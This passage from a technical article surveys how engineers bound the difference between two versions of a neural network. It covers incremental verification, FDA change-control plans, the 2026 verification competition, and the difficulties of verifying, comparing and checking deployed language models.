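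### Reusing earlier proofs

An update can invalidate what an assessor has proved about the old version. If the assessor proved that the old network chooses the correct class throughout 500 small regions, repeating all the proofs for every update could take a lot of computation.

A bound on the difference between the versions can carry over many proofs at once. If the correct class leads by at least 1.5 throughout a region in the old network, and no score there changes by more than 0.4 between versions, it still leads by at least 0.7 in the new one. The assessor can reuse an old proof this way only if it established a large enough lead, not just that the correct class was ahead.

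If that fails, the assessor can reuse the tree of cases from the earlier branch-and-bound search. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) modifies this tree and starts the new search from its final cases, rather than from a single case as usual. Any resulting proof is still sound because the cases cover every possibility even after the weights change, though a poor set of cases can slow the search.

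A search that repeatedly splits cases in two and ends with 1,000 final cases examines 1,999 cases in total. Starting with the final cases avoids at most 999 of these checks, so this step alone can at best roughly halve the work. Larger savings require better splits, which is one reason to modify the old tree before reusing it. The method also adapts its rule for choosing any further splits.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method that estimates how much further each case needs splitting. Such methods require the two versions to have the same architecture and similar weights, so they suit light retraining better than a redesign.

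*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off units that the solver has already ruled out, so that later checks can skip them. This could speed up the repeated checks that narrow down a maximum deviation, because a combination that cannot produce a deviation of 0.2 also cannot produce one of 0.4. But changing the weights may make a ruled-out combination possible, so the assessor would then have to recheck the old conflicts.

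### Rules for updating medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much an authorized device may change before its manufacturer needs permission again. One of its tests is "substantial equivalence", which compares a new device with one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective or raise different questions about its safety. The two devices do not have to give similar outputs for every input.

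Manufacturers of AI devices can also seek permission for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan can spare them a new submission for each significant change (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. A plan should describe the planned modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

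Neither substantial equivalence nor a change control plan requires a bound on the maximum deviation. A manufacturer could still include such a bound in its plan as a condition for releasing an update. For example, a retrained model's output might have to stay within 0.05 of the authorized version's output for all patients outside the groups the plan is meant to help.

The plan should measure this deviation from the authorized version rather than the most recent one. Otherwise, ten updates that each stay within 0.05 of the one before could move the model by as much as 0.5.

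## How far the methods reach on large models

In 2026, verification tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters but often failed on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers underlie today's language models, many of which have billions of parameters. None of the methods described so far comes close to producing a useful bound on the maximum deviation between two models of that size, so engineers settle for narrower guarantees.

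### The 2026 competition

The field's annual competition shows the current limits most clearly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, or groups of related problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

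| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The overall rate of 94% is a poor guide to how the methods will do on a new problem, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its regions and time limits. For example, some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, and some benchmarks leave out every problem that an older method could already prove.

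Nearly every problem concerns a single network. A new benchmark called "isomorphic ACAS Xu" may be an exception. Its name and its file format, which allows several networks, suggest that it compares pairs of aircraft networks, but the organizers have not yet published a description. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems in this benchmark, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to the other four.

On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner. This may not be a real advance, because the benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that wrongly certified everything could therefore go undetected. Another benchmark, which ACT did not enter, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. α,β-CROWN received one penalty there and NeuralSAT received eight.

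The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty. Writing a good verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, but most of the problems that were hard for other verifiers were also hard for Vibecheck.

### What makes a network hard to verify

VGG16 has slightly more parameters than GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million, so parameter count can't be the main obstacle.

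**Unstable units** matter more. A benchmark called Relusplitter shows this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units. One way to do this is to take a unit whose sum s lies between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU always passes s through, and use the identity

s = ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s) + 2

Both new units are unstable, so a solver may have to split on them, whereas before it had nothing to split there. The two leading tools still settled all 120 problems in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. A deliberately basic tool that never splits settled 52 of them.

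The effect of **region size** depends on training. A larger region makes more units unstable in any given network, but engineers can train a network to keep its units stable over the region they plan to verify. In one benchmark that uses image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% of images for two networks built for changes of 2 in 255 grey levels. For two networks built for a much larger region, with changes of 8 in 255, it timed out on only 1.3%. However, the second pair's accuracy on unaltered images was about 57%, compared with about 84% for the first pair.

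Input dimension determines whether a program can tighten a loose bound by splitting the input region, as VeryDiff did on the aircraft networks. The image generators in the table have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

The bounds get looser with depth in transformers too. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tightened them by making their slopes adjustable, and the advantage over earlier methods grew with the number of layers.

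#### Attention

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers replace each token's values with a weighted average of the values of several tokens. Softmax turns scores into these weights, which add up to 1.

Suppose two tokens each have a value of 10 and a score between −1 and 1. Their weighted average is 10 whatever the scores are, but each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. A program that bounds the weights separately will give a range of 2.4 to 17.6 for the average, because it doesn't account for one weight falling when the other rises.

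Attention scores are also hard to bound. Each is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so it isn't linear even before softmax. Softmax is curved everywhere, so splitting the region reduces the error it introduces but never removes it, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear once a solver has fixed it as on or off.

In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain that ordinary zonotopes cannot describe softmax precisely. Richer sets can, but existing versions rely on integer programming, which takes exponential time. Winninger et al. therefore looked for an approximation that avoids integer programming.

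Transformers used in practice also contain layer normalization, which divides a token's values by their standard deviation. The competition's vision transformers replace it with a simpler operation that is linear once training ends, and they have only two or three layers. Even the 77 unsolved problems therefore involve simplified transformers.

#### Memory

α,β-CROWN normally needs all of a network's weights, and large matrices of bound coefficients, on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried two ways of spreading the work over two processors.

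The first divides both the weights and the coefficients. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one layer of 262,144 hidden units. In deeper networks, however, it uses plain intervals for some hidden units to limit communication between the processors. The bounds were still valid but moved by up to 5.6 on a digit network with four layers and by up to 792 on one with six.

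The second stores half the weights on each processor and assembles a layer only when the program needs it. The bounds were identical to the original ones, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But the saving disappears when the program has to split the problem, because it then stores an adjustable slope for each unit in each subproblem. For a digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes as well. That would allow larger networks to fit but would not tighten loose bounds.

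#### An attempt on GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's prediction of the next token stays the same under small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of a prompt. A certificate has to rule out all 50,256 other possible next tokens. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the 50 samples.

These certificates rely on an error estimate multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not quite proofs. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but searches for violations showed that some certificates were false. A factor of 2 removed all the false certificates that the searches had found. This is good evidence for the method, but another search could still find a violation.

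*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies a verifier to language models. It uses CORA, a zonotope-based tool, and acknowledges that such tools must be incomplete to handle large networks.

### Why text is harder than numbers

Suppose the lender uses a language model to answer applicants' questions and wants to know how much a new version can disagree with the current one. Even with a perfect verifier, the lender would have trouble stating the problem.

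#### The inputs are discrete

With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 4 × 10^37 prompts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may need a number of queries proportional to this total. A Lipschitz constant can reduce the number for numerical inputs, but it suits text badly because it concerns distances between embeddings rather than edits to a text. Some tasks also require attention to switch sharply between tokens, which a model forced to have a small constant could not do.

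Most verifiers therefore replace the set of prompts with a continuous region of embeddings. The competition's text benchmark does this for a classifier with 128 hidden units. Its proposers paraphrased each sentence or introduced typing errors, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. But the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

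The certified neighbourhoods of GPT-2 prompts are so small that they probably contain no prompt except the original, because different tokens usually have embeddings much more than 0.002 apart. Such a certificate gives some information about the network's stability, but it doesn't cover what happens when an applicant changes a word.

The lender can avoid both problems if it controls the wording. A form with three blanks and 100 permitted entries for each can produce only a million prompts. The lender could run both models on all of them and find the largest difference in their next-token probabilities, up to rounding error. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* similarly recommends sets of inputs with a compact logical description, which a verifier can analyse without listing every input.

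#### The outputs are random

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks a token at random. Two identical models can therefore give different answers to the same question, so the lender has to compare the probabilities of answers rather than single answers.

One suitable measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Suppose this distance is at most t for the next token, whatever text comes before it. One can then pair the two random choices so that they match with a probability of at least 1 − t at each step. A whole answer of T tokens matches with a probability of at least (1 − t)^T, so

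distance between whole answers ≤ 1 − (1 − t)^T

With t = 0.001 and T = 500, the limit is 0.39, so even a proof that the models almost agree on every token would allow a large difference between their answers. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but then a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can alter one token and everything after it.

#### Nobody agrees on the measure

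Total variation treats all differences alike. If one model always writes "You qualify" and the other always writes "You are eligible", the distance is 1, the maximum, although an applicant would learn the same thing from both. Counting shared words can make opposite answers seem similar, since "You do qualify" and "You do not qualify" differ by only one word.

The lender could use another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. That may work well on average, but the judge then becomes part of D. A worst-case search would look for answers that the judge misclassifies as well as answers that differ in meaning, and a proof would have to cover all three networks.

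For now, a worst-case bound makes most sense for a narrow output, such as the probability that the model's next token is "yes" rather than "no".

### Proofs about real numbers, models that round

An allowance for rounding is harder to calculate for a large language model because the simple worst-case formula from the previous section may give a bound too large to be useful. Suppose a layer adds 4,096 products and rounds each step to 11 binary digits. Then n · u = 4,096 × 2^−11 = 2, so the formula allows an error of up to twice the sum of the products' absolute values. Adding the products in 32-bit arithmetic, as much hardware does, reduces this factor to about 0.0002 per layer. But the errors still pass through dozens of layers, and the worst-case bound on them can grow at each one.

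The verifiers also introduce rounding errors, since α,β-CROWN, for example, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers state that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They do not claim this for graphics processors, which large networks need.

Rounding complicates even checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. If a network's highest output was 0.99995 and the property required it to stay below 1, one tool could prove the property while another submitted the input that produced 0.99995 as a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output missed a violation by at most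 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different environment could still change the verdict in very close cases.

### Proving that two programs compute the same function

When the two models have the same weights and differ only in their code, engineers can avoid searching over inputs. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* introduced a tool for this case in March 2026, called Emerge, which compares the operations in the two programs. For instance, one library may compute a layer with "linear" and another with "addmm", which takes the weights in a transposed table. Emerge runs both programs, finds that two intermediate results match, and proposes a general rule that would explain the match. If the rule passes its checks, Emerge treats the two operations as the same and moves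 on to the operations that use their results.

The computation required depends on the number of operations rather than the number of possible inputs. Emerge matched two widely used implementations of five language models, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. The Mistral model has about 160,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers.

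The result is only partly proved. Across the five models, Emerge used 86 rule instances. A solver proved 64 of them. The other 22 only passed random tests, mainly because they involved attention routines whose code the solver could not analyse. If one of these 22 is false, the conclusion may be false too. The solver also treats arithmetic as exact, so its proofs do not cover ordinary rounding differences.

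Emerge nonetheless detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones. In one of the new bugs, when the user chose certain faster routines, both libraries ignored a setting that scales GPT-2's attention. Two of the three bugs Emerge missed were in code branches that the test inputs never reached. This weakness is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network. The developers have not yet tried Emerge on a model with 200 billion parameters.

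The method cannot compare a model with a compressed or retrained version, because those really do compute different functions.

### Checking a model behind a service

If the lender buys access to a language model, it may want to know whether the provider is running the agreed version. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model.

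When the lender has its own copy of the reference, it can send the same prompts to the model and the reference and apply a statistical test to the two sets of answers. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin named this approach Model Equality Testing and tried it on commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of the 31 services differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights.

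The number of answers the test needs depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the reference answers "yes" to some prompt half of the time. If the served model answers "yes" 70% of the time, about 90 answers from each model give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the served model answers "yes" 52% of the time, the same test needs about 9,800 answers from each.

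An alarm is evidence that the models differ on those prompts, but it may not indicate fraud. With enough answers, a test for exact equality will also detect harmless rounding differences, so the lender should decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate. The absence of an alarm shows even less, since the models could still differ on prompts the lender did not try. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to build two models that differ on some inputs but that no efficient query-based test can tell apart.

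A cryptographic proof gives stronger evidence of which model ran. In the system of Qu and colleagues, the provider attaches to an answer a proof that the agreed model produced it. The proof does not reveal the weights, and takes less than 25 seconds to produce for GPT-2. It supports the premise that a bound applies to the deployed model, but does not limit how far that model can depart from any other.

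### Estimating rare disagreements

The lender may care less about the maximum disagreement than about how often the models seriously disagree. If each prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious disagreement, a service that receives a billion prompts a day has about a 63% chance of at least one each day.

The methods of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu, described earlier, could in principle estimate such probabilities if the rare event were a disagreement between two models instead of a particular word. But so far they work on one small model at a time, and they estimate the probability without guaranteeing an upper limit on it.

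### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

The general verifiers treat a network as a list of operations and ignore its purpose. A person who understands how a network solves its task may be able to write a much shorter proof. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy, using methods that ranged from checking every possible list to reasoning from how the attention layer finds the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

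A lower bound on accuracy does not bound the worst case unless it reaches 100%. The proofs also gave looser bounds as small, patternless errors in different parts of the network added up, and a larger model has many more places for such errors to occur.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) addresses worst-case disagreement for small parts of a transformer. The method isolates the part responsible for one task and fixes a finite set of inputs and possible answers. A solver can then check whether the part and its proposed explanation are equivalent on that set. A proof of equivalence guarantees agreement, but only for the isolated part and the listed inputs.
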